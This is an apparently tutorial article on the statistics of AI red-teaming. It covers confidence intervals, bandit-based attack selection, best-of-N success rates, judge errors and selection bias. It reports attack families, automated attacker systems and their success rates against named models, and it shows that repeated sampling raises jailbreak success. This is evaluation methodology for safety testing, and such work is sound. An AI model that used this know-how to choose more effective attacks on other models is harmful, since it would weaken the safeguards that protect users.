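# Confidence intervals for AI failure rates when red-teamers choose each probe from earlier responses

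## Red-teaming as adaptive data collection

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking an AI model to find out how it misbehaves. A tester sends the model a prompt or holds a conversation with it, and a scoring rule (a human grader, another model or a programmatic check) marks the result as acceptable or not. Each prompt or conversation is a probe, and each unacceptable response is a failure. Most papers in the field report the failure rate as an "attack success rate" (ASR), because a failure by the model is a success for the attacker.

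Suppose a model fails on 24 of 200 probes. The observed failure rate is 12%, but another 200 similar probes might well give 10% or 15%, so a developer needs a confidence interval, which is a range of plausible values for the underlying rate. The standard formulas suit probes fixed in advance or drawn independently of one another. Red-teamers usually choose each prompt based on what the model has just done, and with such adaptive probing the standard intervals can miss the true rate more often than they should.

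### Intervals for independent probes

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure designed to produce a range that contains the true failure rate in 95% of many repetitions of the whole evaluation. That 95% is the procedure's nominal coverage. Its actual coverage, the share of repetitions in which the range does contain the true rate, can be lower.

The most common procedure is the Wald interval. For n probes with an observed failure rate p̂, it is

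p̂ ± 1.96·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

With 24 failures in 200 probes, p̂ is 0.12, the square root is 0.023, and the interval runs from 7.5% to 16.5%. The square root is the standard error, which estimates how much p̂ would vary if the test were repeated. The factor is 1.96 because a normal (bell-shaped) distribution has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The formula relies on independence in two ways. The variances of independent outcomes add up, which puts the n under the square root, and by the textbook form of the central limit theorem, an average of independent outcomes is approximately normal.

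Even with independent probes, the Wald interval does badly when failures are rare. If a model's true failure rate is 2%, the chance of seeing no failures in 30 probes is 0.98³⁰, or 54.5%. In that case p̂ and its standard error are both 0, so the interval is the single point 0 and misses the true rate. Overall, the interval contains the true rate only about 45% of the time.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulation to measure the shortfall in coverage. They drew true rates uniformly between 0 and 1, generated 200 data sets for each rate and sample size, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 independent questions, the 95% Wald interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. This average overstates coverage at the low failure rates where red-teamers most need the interval. At a true rate of 2%, 100 probes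 give a coverage of about 87%.

Two older intervals repair the defect. The Wilson interval collects every candidate rate p for which p̂ lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, with the standard error computed from p itself instead of from p̂. Solving for p gives, with z = 1.96,

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The Clopper-Pearson interval works directly from the binomial distribution, the distribution of the number of failures X in n independent trials with one common failure probability. After x observed failures, its limits L and U solve

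P(X ≥ x | L) = 0.025 and P(X ≤ x | U) = 0.025

with L set to 0 if x = 0 and U set to 1 if x = n. For no failures in 30 probes, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 11.4% and the Clopper-Pearson interval from 0 to 11.6%, and both contain the true 2%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or a simple Bayesian interval, because Clopper-Pearson tends to come out wider than necessary.

Both repairs deal with small samples and extreme rates, but both still require the n outcomes to be independent trials with the same chance of failure.

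### A model of adaptive probing

Statisticians describe adaptive choice with the multi-armed bandit, which takes its name from slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payout rates and decides, pull by pull, which one to play. In red-teaming an "arm" is an attack family, a class of probes that the tester treats as one option, such as role-play prompts or prompts in slang. Bibaut and Kallus (2024), in *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments*, set out a general version of the model. For red-teaming it has these parts:

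- Rounds t = 1, 2, …, T, with one probe in each.
- The history H_t: every probe and response before round t.
- The family A_t that the tester picks in round t, out of K families.
- The selection probability e_t(k) = P(A_t = k | H_t), the chance, given the history, that the next probe comes from family k.
- The outcome Y_t, equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.
- A fixed failure rate p_k for each family, so that P(Y_t = 1 | H_t, A_t = k) = p_k.

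After T rounds, family k has received N_k probes, and its observed rate p̂_k is its number of failures divided by N_k.

The statistical model allows any selection rule. Its only restriction, the last item in the list, is that once a probe's family is known, the history gives no further information about whether the probe will fail. This requires that the AI model, the scoring rule, and the method of producing probes within each family stay the same in every round, and that each probe start a fresh conversation.

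Under an adaptive rule the outcomes Y_t are dependent. A failure in round 3 may send the tester to another family in round 4, and the chance of failure in round 4 changes with it. A weaker property survives. Write p(A_t) for the failure rate of whichever family the tester picked, and let

D_t = Y_t − p(A_t)

be the error in round t, the outcome minus its conditional failure probability. If the tester picks family k, the expected outcome is p_k and the expected error is p_k − p_k = 0. This holds for every family, so averaging over the tester's choice changes nothing:

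E[D_t | H_t] = Σ_k e_t(k)·(p_k − p_k) = 0

An error with mean zero given the history is called a martingale difference. The term comes from gambling. A player may use all past results to choose the next table and stake, but if every bet is fair, no such scheme gives an expected gain.

For example, suppose the model fails on 10% of probes from one family. The error is then +0.9 with probability 0.1 and −0.1 with probability 0.9, which averages to zero. After a failure, the tester switches to a family with a 40% failure rate. The error is now +0.6 with probability 0.4 and −0.4 with probability 0.6, so its spread is larger but its average is still zero.

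Like independent errors, martingale differences from different rounds are uncorrelated. If round s comes before round t, the history H_t already includes D_s, so E[D_s·D_t] = E[D_s·E[D_t | H_t]] = 0. The variance of the total error is therefore still the sum of the separate variances. Given the family, D_t has variance p(A_t)·(1 − p(A_t)), but the family depends on earlier outcomes, so the sum of these conditional variances over a run is unpredictable, unlike with independent errors. Bibaut and Kallus attribute the failure of normal approximations to this unpredictability. The observed rate p̂_k can also be biased, because its denominator, N_k, depends partly on the same outcomes.

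### Fixed lists, bandit rules and improvising testers

With a fixed list of prompts, the schedule alone determines which family comes next, so the selection probabilities do not depend on the model's earlier responses. The same is true of round robin, which cycles through the families in order, and of drawing each family at random with a constant probability.

A bandit rule computes the next choice from the record so far, trading exploration of little-tested families against exploitation of productive ones. Three rules dominate in red-teaming:

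- Epsilon-greedy picks the family with the highest observed failure rate with probability 1 − ε and a random family with probability ε.
- The upper confidence bound rule (UCB) picks the family with the largest value of p̂_k + c·√(ln n / N_k), where n is the number of probes so far and c sets the size of the bonus for little-tested families.
- Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each family's failure rate, draws one value from each distribution, and picks the family with the highest draw.

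The three methods produce very different selection probabilities. With ten families, ε = 0.1 and random picks drawn from all ten, epsilon-greedy selects the current leader with probability 0.91 and each other family with probability 0.01. UCB, ties aside, selects the family with the highest upper confidence bound with probability 1. Thompson sampling's probabilities lie in between and shift gradually. The usual version starts each family at a uniform distribution, which becomes Beta(f + 1, m − f + 1) after f failures in m probes. If one family has produced one failure in four probes and another is untested, the first has the distribution Beta(2, 4), whose mean is 1/3, and the untested family produces the higher draw with probability 2/3.

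In *RedTWIZ*, Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025) ran all three rules and round robin against Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each run began with 200 round-robin conversations, and the rule under study then allocated 200 more. The table gives failures over probes for the second 200 conversations.

| Attack family | Round robin | Epsilon-greedy (ε = 0.3) | UCB (c = 2) | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
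| Utility Coding Exploit | 16/29 | 5/6 | 3/4 | 0/0 |
| Security Events Exploit | 23/29 | 8/9 | 30/35 | 15/22 |
| Code Completion | 24/28 | 126/147 | 51/57 | 105/121 |
| Code Translation | 27/29 | 9/11 | 23/28 | 2/2 |
| RedTreez | 25/28 | 8/10 | 11/13 | 0/0 |
| Red-DAT | 24/29 | 4/7 | 30/36 | 22/27 |
| MRT-Ferret | 25/28 | 10/10 | 20/27 | 24/28 |

Epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling used most of their probes on Code Completion, although three other families had higher observed failure rates in the round-robin run. Thompson sampling sent no probes to two families and only two to Code Translation, both of which produced failures. For Code Translation, the Wald interval is the single point 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 34% to 100%. The adaptive rules reached overall failure rates of 84% to 85%. The paper reports 78% for round robin, but its rows add up to 164 failures in 200 probes,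 or 82%, so adapting may gain only two or three points on this model. The gap is much larger on Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, where Horal and colleagues report 29% for round robin and 70.5% for Thompson sampling.

A human tester follows no written rule for choosing the next probe. After a hedged answer to a role-play prompt, the tester might push harder, change the topic or take a break. Each option presumably has some probability, but nobody can write it down, and another tester would have different probabilities. The tester also decides when to stop, often because they have found something interesting. In the statistical model, e_t exists but is unknown, which rules out any correction that needs its value.

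Automated attackers built on language models can leave the same gap in the record. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's automated red-teamer, which is designed to refine attacks through repeated interaction, as human testers do. In one test set-up, the attacker could work through ten tasks in sequence, carry lessons between attempts and choose its next task without following a formula. The paper also shows why developers accept this complication. With an equal budget of queries to the target, an attacker that worked sequentially broke more test cases than one that made independent attempts, and its lead grew as the budget rose.

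### Adaptive systems and their intervals in 2025 and 2026

*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft Research system that uses closed-loop allocation to spread 1,000 or 3,200 rounds over 12 risk categories. The system first scans each category once. After that, it requests a probe based on a stored case every fourth round and chooses the category by Thompson sampling in the other rounds. The comparison condition replays stored prompts unchanged, in data set order. Zhang and colleagues say that the resulting rates describe what the search discovers and do not estimate how often failures occur in deployment. They also ask for sample counts and uncertainty intervals before anyone draws conclusions from small differences between models.

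The bandit model's fixed failure probability p_k is at best an approximation for their system. The model that writes the probes receives recent results from the chosen category and must vary its approach, so a probe in round 900 may have a different chance of failure than one from the same category in round 10.

The unit of counting also varies. *Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) treats ten attack styles as bandit arms and chooses among them by epsilon-greedy or UCB. It reports ASR@1, which allows one prompt per harmful request, and ASR@10, which allows ten and counts the request as a success if any prompt works. Against Llama-2-7B, the UCB version scores 33.7% on ASR@1 and 99.0% on ASR@10. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that this kind of repeated sampling changes the quantity being estimated.

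Some recent papers attach intervals to feedback-driven results, generally using the standard formulas. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports a 70% success rate for a response-guided attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a Wilson interval from 60.4% to 78.1% on 100 cases. It treats the rate as a binomial proportion because each outcome is binary, but the trials must also be independent and share one success probability. An attacker can come close to meeting these conditions if it starts afresh on every case, but not if it carries lessons between cases.

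*SIR* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is an example of the second sort. Its system makes up to ten attempts on each of 50 test cases and stops attacking a case after the first success. Failed attempts contribute to a library of attack ideas shared by all later attempts on any case. Against Claude Opus 4.6, the system succeeded on 27 of the 50 cases, or 54%, with a Wilson interval of 40.4% to 67.0%. The interval is calculated correctly, but the formula doesn't account for the outcome on one case influencing how the system attacks the next. Xiong and colleagues call their intervals nominal and acknowledge the dependence between cases alongside their significance tests on the same cases.

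The decision to stop can also depend on the data. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacking model in three runs and tracked how varied its attacks remained compared with the untrained model's. The intervals came from the bootstrap, which here redrew the test items with replacement 2,000 times and took the middle 95% of the recomputed values. Training ended after checkpoints at which the interval lay below the target of 0.75 in all three runs. The final checks then met the criterion, with upper limits between 0.68 and 0.70. Tava calls these intervals nominal because the decision to stop drew on the results. The study measured diversity, but the same objection would apply to a failure rate.

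A large sample does not remove the difficulty. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran 10,000 trials against Llama-3-70B with randomly composed attack instructions and another 10,000 in which a neural version of Thompson sampling picked each instruction from 500 random candidates. Random composition produced 876 failures, and the more aggressive adaptive setting produced 4,500. The Wald intervals are 8.2% to 9.3% and 44.0% to 46.0%. Both are narrow, yet they lie almost 35 percentage points apart for the same target model.

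## Choosing which failure rate to estimate

Zymet and colleagues' counts for Llama-3-70B give two narrow intervals almost 35 percentage points apart because each estimates the failure rate for a different mix of attacks. Before choosing a formula, a tester has to choose the target rate, the precisely defined failure rate that the interval should contain.

### How allocation changes the pooled rate

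Suppose a model fails on 2% of probes from one attack family, 5% from another and 20% from a third. A tester who divides the probes equally should expect a pooled failure rate of (2 + 5 + 20)/3 = 9%. A bandit rule that ends up sending 10%, 10% and 80% of its probes to the three families should produce about 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.8 × 20 = 16.7%. With 1,000 probes, Wald intervals around these rates run from 7.2% to 10.8% and from 14.4% to 19.0%, so a reader could easily conclude that the second test involved a worse model, even though the model is the same.

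The 16.7% differs from every family's failure rate and from the mean failure rate over a prompt bank, a fixed list of prompts from which the tester draws. If the bank holds 500, 300 and 200 prompts from the three families, that mean is 6.5%. If the families make up 90%, 8% and 2% of real use, the failure rate in use is 2.6%.

All of these are weighted averages of the form Σ_k w_k·p_k. In the pooled rate, the weight of family k is N_k/T, its share of the probes, so the selection rule sets the weights. A tester who has recorded results by family can replace those weights with stated ones afterwards, but the precision may be poor. For a split fixed in advance, the standard error of the weighted average is

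√(Σ_k w_k²·p_k(1 − p_k)/N_k)

For the 90/8/2 mixture and 1,000 probes, this is 0.7 percentage points under equal allocation and 1.3 points under the 10/10/80 split, which assigns 800 probes to a family that makes up 2% of use.

### The main target rates

In the table below, θ_i is the chance that the model fails on prompt i in a single attempt, and a campaign is one complete run of a red-teaming procedure from a fresh start.

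| Target rate | Definition | What it tells a decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| One attack family | p_k | Whether a defence against this kind of attack works |
| Mean over a prompt bank | Average of θ_i over every prompt in the bank | Whether a new version does better than the old one on the same prompts |
| Stated mixture of uses | Σ_k w_k·p_k, where w_k is the share of use in family k | How many failures to expect in service |
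| Average over the probes sent | (1/T)·Σ_t p(A_t) | How vulnerable the model was to this particular run of testing |
| Worst prompt found | θ_i for the prompt with the worst record | How reliably an attacker could repeat the exploit |
| Campaign success | Chance that a fresh campaign finds at least one failure | Whether an attacker with the same method and budget would probably get through |

The pooled rate estimates the average failure rate over the probes sent. This average is a legitimate target and has valid confidence intervals, but its value changes from run to run. Estimating the failure rate for the worst prompt or for a campaign generally requires new data, from retesting the prompt or repeating the campaign.

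A model with a low average failure rate can still be almost certain to fail at least once over many queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines aggregate risk as the chance of at least one failure when a model answers each of n queries once, or 1 − Π(1 − θ_i), where θ_i is the chance of failure on query i. If every query has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, the aggregate risk is 63% for 100,000 queries and above 99.99% for a million. The paper also defines behaviour frequency, the share of queries whose θ_i exceeds a threshold, which can differ between models with the same average failure rate. With a threshold of 50%, behaviour frequency is 0 for a model that fails 1% of the time on every query, and 1% for a model that always fails on 1% of queries and never on the rest.

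Evaluators also need to choose carefully whether to count failures by prompt or by response. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. The exact 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response. That rate would be more useful for a deployment decision because users receive individual responses.

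### When two attack success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues, in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when a difference between two attack success rates supports a conclusion about the models or the attacks. They begin with a "probabilistic threat model", which has three parts: a criterion s for which responses truly count as failures, a distribution D of harmful requests, and the conditions under which the attacker works, such as resources and information. In the simplest case, the target rate is

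α = P(s(L(P); P) = 1), with P drawn from D

where L(P) is the model's response to request P. A comparison is meaningful if it meets two conditions. Conceptual coherence requires that the two target rates be worth comparing in the first place. Measurement validity requires that the observed rates measure those targets accurately. Their analogy for a failure of coherence is a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the standard treatment. A larger sample would narrow both intervals without making the comparison any fairer.

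One of their examples comes from a paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack, Generation Exploitation, against 31% for an older one, GCG. For each harmful request, Generation Exploitation drew eight responses under each of 49 decoding settings, which control how randomly the model picks its words. A scoring model then chose the most promising of the 392 responses. GCG got only one response per request, so the paper in effect compared success within 392 attempts with success in one. If a request has a 1% chance of success per response, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%.

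Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the decoding experiment on two Llama 2 chat models with 100 requests and 49 responses per setting. The single-attempt failure rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (the settings with the most randomness), but the share of requests with at least one failure in 49 attempts rose with temperature. This second rate depends on how failures are spread across requests. If a model always fails on 20 requests and never on the other 80, the 49-attempt rate is also 20%. If it fails one time in five on every request, the 49-attempt rate is almost 100%. Higher temperatures moved the models towards the second pattern.

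In another test, they sent Llama 2 7B Chat 160 harmful requests with no attack, 50 times each at a high temperature. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study of 17 attack methods reported 88% for the best method on this model, with about 50 attempts and a different judge. Much of an elaborate attack's apparent effectiveness may therefore come from the number of attempts.

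Comparisons between risk areas can also fail. A model may have a higher failure rate on "adult content" than on "crime" only because the two sets of prompts differ in difficulty. Chouldechova and colleagues accept such a comparison when both sets follow the distribution of harmful requests from actual users, because the rates then describe real use.

### Success within N attempts

An attacker who can automate attempts cares about the chance of at least one success in N tries. Averaged over K harmful requests, this target is

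ASR@N = (1/K)·Σ_i [1 − (1 − θ_i)^N]

Here θ_i covers the whole process for request i, in which the attacker writes a prompt, the model answers and the judge scores the answer. The formula requires independent attempts, so it applies to an attacker who samples repeatedly but not to one who learns from each refusal.

Measuring ASR@1000 directly takes up to 1,000 attempts on every request. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, introduce SABER, a method for extrapolating it from fewer. SABER assumes that the θ_i follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β (this α is unrelated to the target rate above). The method has three steps:

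1. Make n attempts on each request and count the successes.
2. Find the α and β that make those counts most likely.
3. Use the fitted distribution to predict the share of requests that survive N attempts.

Under the Beta distribution, the expected share of survivors is

E[(1 − θ)^N] = Γ(α + β)·Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β)·Γ(α + β + N)] ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)]·N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The share of survivors therefore falls as a power of N. A small α means that many requests have success probabilities close to zero, so the last survivors hold out for a long time. Dividing the approximation at N by the same approximation at n removes the constant and gives the version that Feng and colleagues prefer:

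ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)·(n/N)^α

For example, if 80% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and the fitted α is 0.4, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.2 × 0.1^0.4, or 92%.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 requests with three attackers, two target models and two judges. Using 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted ASR@1000 with a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which plugs each request's observed success rate into the formula for ASR@N, had an error of 12.04 points. The simpler method assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts can never succeed, so it tends to underestimate ASR@1000. SABER's largest error was also an underestimate, of about six points.

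The ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts, N. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the letters of a prompt succeeded less often on the first attempt than an attack called ADV-LLM, but they had overtaken it by 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, their success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. A developer who defends only against the attack with the highest single-attempt rate may miss one that succeeds more often over many attempts.

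SABER's confidence interval carries the uncertainty in α through the last formula but treats ASR@n as exact and the Beta shape as correct. If the 159 requests represent a larger population, an ASR@100 of 80% has a standard error of about three percentage points, which the interval leaves out. Feng and colleagues stress that the fitted parameters apply only to one set of requests and one combination of attacker, model and judge.

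The Beta assumption matters because it cannot be fully checked against the data. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that n attempts per task determine the success rate within k attempts only for k up to n. For larger k, different distributions of θ can produce the same pattern of counts but imply different success rates. Testing more tasks with n attempts each does not generally remove this ambiguity.

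They also give a conservative interval that needs no Beta assumption. Let R(k) be the share of tasks in the population that survive k attempts, and let a and b be Clopper-Pearson limits for R(n). Then, for k ≥ n,

a^(k/n) ≤ R(k) ≤ b

The upper limit holds because extra attempts can only reduce the number of survivors. The lower limit assumes that all tasks are equally hard, and any variation in difficulty leaves more survivors. Suppose 20 of 100 randomly drawn requests survive 100 attempts each. The Clopper-Pearson limits on the survival rate are 12.7% and 29.2%, so ASR@1000 is between 71% and practically 100%. SABER's 92% falls inside this range, but most of its apparent precision comes from the Beta assumption. The full set of counts can narrow the range considerably in some cases, but not in all. For Llama-3-70B on mathematics problems with 16 attempts each, Singh and Singh found that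 the share of problems unsolved after 1,000 attempts remained uncertain by a factor of more than 2,600, even with sampling noise removed.

This limit also applies to adaptive allocation. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) give extra attempts to hard problems before fitting a Beta model. Singh and Singh accept that this can help, but point out that the number of attempts then depends on earlier outcomes, and that oversampling hard tasks cannot by itself identify success rates at much larger k.

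### Errors in prompts and judges

A high "failure rate" is weak evidence that a model is unsafe if answering the prompts would not clearly violate policy. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten "harmful" prompts about political activities from the study of 17 attacks. They judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

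Automated judges add a second source of error. If a judge flags a share TPR of true failures (its true positive rate) and a share FPR of acceptable responses (its false positive rate), the expected observed rate is

E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

where α is again the true failure rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both fail half the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The observed rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of failures and flags 16% of acceptable responses from one model, against 90% and 30% for the other.

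False positives bias the estimate most when true failures are rare. With a true rate of 2%, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, the expected observed rate is 6.7%. After 10,000 independent probes, the Wald interval runs from about 6.2% to 7.2%, which excludes the true rate, and more probes would only narrow it around the wrong value. The bias grows when each request is attempted repeatedly. If a model never fails but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses, independently each time, the judge will flag at least one response within 392 attempts on 98% of requests.

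*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides evidence that this happens in practice. The paper tests four automated judges against human labels for 6,642 responses that another judge had flagged as harmful. On a subset balanced between harmful and harmless responses, the four judges did little better than chance. This test was hard because it left out the many obvious refusals that the first judge had marked harmless, so it does not measure the judges' accuracy on ordinary red-teaming output. It does measure their accuracy on the kind of responses that are counted as successes in an attack success rate. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate, which samples many responses, had the lowest rate after each rate was multiplied by the share of flagged responses that were actually harmful.

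Solving the formula for α gives a correction, the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

α̂ = (observed rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

In the example above, (0.067 − 0.05)/0.85 recovers the true rate of 2%. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee and colleagues (2025) estimate the two error rates from a calibration set (a sample of responses with human labels) and construct an interval for the corrected rate. The corrected rate is sensitive to calibration errors. If the tester estimates the FPR at 4% instead of 5%, the corrected rate rises from 2% to 3.1%.

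*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction becomes unstable as its denominator, TPR − FPR, approaches zero. Reusing one calibration set for several models is also risky. On a set of biology questions, one judge's denominator was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Also in biology, a comparison that used shared calibration ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence.

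Adaptive probing raises a similar difficulty within a single model. If the judge's error rates differ between attack families, a calibration set from early probes may not suit the families that dominate later. The selection rule also uses the judge's verdicts, so it will choose a family more often if the judge often marks that family's harmless responses as failures. Human labels from each family would let the tester correct each family's failure rate before combining the rates.

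### Inputs the probes never reach

Even with a perfect judge and a valid interval, results apply only to the kinds of input that the tester sampled. Kaur gives a short proof. Let Q be the distribution of test inputs and P the distribution of inputs in deployment. Suppose the model fails on every input in some region A and nowhere else. Its failure rate is then Q(A) in testing and P(A) in deployment, and Q(A) can be close to 0 while P(A) is close to 1. A test run without failures can therefore put an upper limit on the rate under Q, but not on the rate under P unless the tester assumes some link between the two distributions.

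One possible way to link the test and deployment failure rates is to assume a limit on how much more common any kind of input is in deployment than in testing. If P(A) ≤ c·Q(A) for every set of inputs A, the deployment failure rate is at most c times the test rate. With no failures in 520 independent probes, the one-sided 95% upper limit under Q is 0.57%, so c = 10 would give a limit of 5.7% under P. If deployment includes any kind of input that testing leaves out, no finite c exists. Jones and colleagues make the stronger assumption that P and Q are the same. Estimating the rate under a stated mixture of uses also requires assuming that the tester's probes within each family fail as often as real inputs from that family.

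Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, puts numbers on the problem. One example is a self-driving car whose tests rarely include snow and whose owner lives in a snowy region. Let the dangerous region have probability ε in testing and δ in deployment, and let L be the difference between the failure rates inside and outside it. If a safe and an unsafe model behave identically outside the region, then for any estimator based on m independent test inputs, the worst-case expected error is at least

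(δL/4)·(1 − ε)^m

With ε = 1/10,000, δ = 1/2, L = 1 and 1,000 probes, the error is at least 11 percentage points.

Testers who choose their own inputs may do better, because they can look for snow. Srivastava's lower bound for adaptive testers is only (εL/4)·(1 − mε), or about 0.002 percentage points with the same ε, L and number of probes. Its construction uses a hidden region that is, on average, as rare in deployment as in testing. To show that an adaptive tester can miss a region that is common in deployment, Srivastava makes the cryptographic assumption that the inputs that trigger failures are practically impossible to find without a secret key.

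Adaptive testers can also narrow coverage. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on red-teaming as measurement, compares 50 testers who each spend an hour across many attack categories with five experts who each spend ten hours on a single category. The experts find harder attacks, while the larger group covers more of the possible inputs. A bandit rule that settles on one productive family automatically narrows testing as the experts do, and its results provide little evidence about the families it abandoned.

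## How adaptive choice and early stopping bias the observed rate

Adaptive allocation shifts the pooled failure rate by changing the mixture of attacks. It also biases the observed rate p̂_k within each attack family, which is harder to notice. The bias is the average of p̂_k over many repetitions of the whole test, minus the true rate p_k. With a fixed schedule of probes, the bias is zero. It becomes negative if the rule sends more probes to families that have already produced failures. Stopping at a failure, or reporting only the family with the highest observed rate, makes it positive.

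### A test with three probes

*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2018) gives an example small enough to work out by hand. A tester sends one probe from each of two families, then a third from whichever family has the higher observed failure rate, with ties going to family 1. Suppose the model fails on half of all probes from each family. The first two probes then have four equally likely results. The last two columns average over the outcome of the third probe.

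| Family 1, first probe | Family 2, first probe | Third probe | Observed rate, family 1 | Observed rate, family 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failure | No failure | Family 1 | 25% | 0% |
| No failure | Failure | Family 2 | 0% | 75% |
| Failure | No failure | Family 1 | 75% | 0% |
| Failure | Failure | Family 1 | 75% | 100% |
| Average | | | 43.75% | 43.75% |

Both families come out more than six points too low. To get the general formula, imagine that family 1 always received a second probe, which would make its observed rate unbiased. The rule withholds that probe only when family 1 starts with a harmless response and family 2 with a failure, which has probability (1 − p₁)·p₂. The observed rate then stays at 0, where a second probe would have raised it to p₁/2 on average. Hence

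bias of family 1 = −½·p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂

Family 2 gets a second probe in exactly the same case, straight after a failure. That probe pulls its observed rate down from 100% to (1 + p₂)/2 on average, so

bias of family 2 = −½·p₂(1 − p₂)·(1 − p₁)

If both true rates are 5%, family 1 averages 4.9% and family 2 only 2.7%. (Nie and colleagues' text says that family 1 has the worse bias when both rates are near zero, but their formulas give the opposite.)

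The counts themselves are fine. With both rates at 50%, family 1 receives 1.75 probes on average and produces 0.875 failures, which is exactly half. The bias appears when each run divides its failures by its own number of probes. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, prove that the expected number of failures in a family always equals p_k·E[N_k], provided E[N_k] is finite, even if the data decide when the test ends. From this they derive

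E[p̂_k] − p_k = −Cov(p̂_k, N_k)/E[N_k]

The covariance is positive if runs with a high observed rate tend to contain more probes from that family. In the example it is 0.109, and dividing by 1.75 gives the 6.25 points. A tester who can repeat the campaign many times could therefore shrink the bias toward zero by adding up failures and probes across campaigns before dividing. The pooled rate of a fixed-length test does not have this bias, because its denominator is always T.

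### When the bias is negative

Nie and colleagues' theorem rests on two conditions. Under the first, which they call Exploit, a rule that would pick family k at one observed rate must also pick it at a higher rate if everything else, including the number of probes, stays the same. Under the second, independence of irrelevant options (IIO), when the rule does not pick family k, that family's results do not affect which of the others it picks.

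If a rule meets both conditions and the number of rounds is fixed in advance, then E[p̂_k] ≤ p_k for every family. Equality holds only if the number of probes a family receives does not depend on its own results. With two families, the Exploit condition alone is enough. Nie and colleagues show that epsilon-greedy, its purely greedy version (ε = 0) and a UCB variant called lil' UCB meet both conditions. Shin and colleagues confirm that the usual Thompson sampling for binary outcomes also produces negative bias.

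The rule tends to bias observed rates downward because later probes correct early overestimates but not early underestimates. Suppose two families each have a true failure rate of 30%, and the first ten probes of each produce five failures in one and one in the other. Their observed rates are 50% and 10%, each off by 20 points. The rule then sends 40 more probes to the family with the higher rate. These add about 12 failures, bringing its total to about 17 out of 50, or 34%. The other family gets no more probes and stays at 10%, so the average of the two observed rates is about 22%, which is too low.

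A tester with a different aim can reverse the sign of the bias. Someone who wants to cover many kinds of attack may leave a family as soon as it produces a failure and keep trying the families that have not produced one. High observed rates then go with few probes, so the covariance is negative and the observed rates are too high on average. Nobody can write down a human tester's selection probabilities, but we can often tell which of these two habits the tester had, and therefore which direction of bias to expect.

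### The size of the bias

Nie and colleagues measured the bias in simulations with normally distributed outcomes (standard deviation 1) instead of binary ones. One simulation had two distributions, with means of 1.0 and 0.75, and another had five, with means from 0.25 to 1.0. After 8 to 40 draws, the greedy, epsilon-greedy (ε = 0.1) and lil' UCB algorithms all had large biases over 1,000 runs, between −0.25 and −0.37 standard deviations of a single outcome.

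Longer runs reduce the bias only if the rule keeps returning to families whose early probes found few failures. Epsilon-greedy does this, and its bias practically vanished, while the greedy rule's bias was still about −0.2 after 1,000 draws. *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) describes an extreme case in which the first observation permanently decides which arm to sample. In red-teaming, this would mean that the tester drops a family permanently if its first probe is harmless, and otherwise gives it the whole remaining budget. A family with a true failure rate of 20% would then show 0% in four runs out of five and roughly 20% in the fifth, for an average of about 4%, however large the budget.

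Individual estimates can still be too high when the average bias is negative. In another simulation, with five distributions, 100 draws and 10,000 runs per rule, Nie and colleagues counted how many of the five observed means fell below their true values. All five did in 5% to 8% of runs, and at least three did in 59% to 74%, depending on the rule. A tester with only one campaign therefore cannot correct a family's observed rate by adding a fixed amount.

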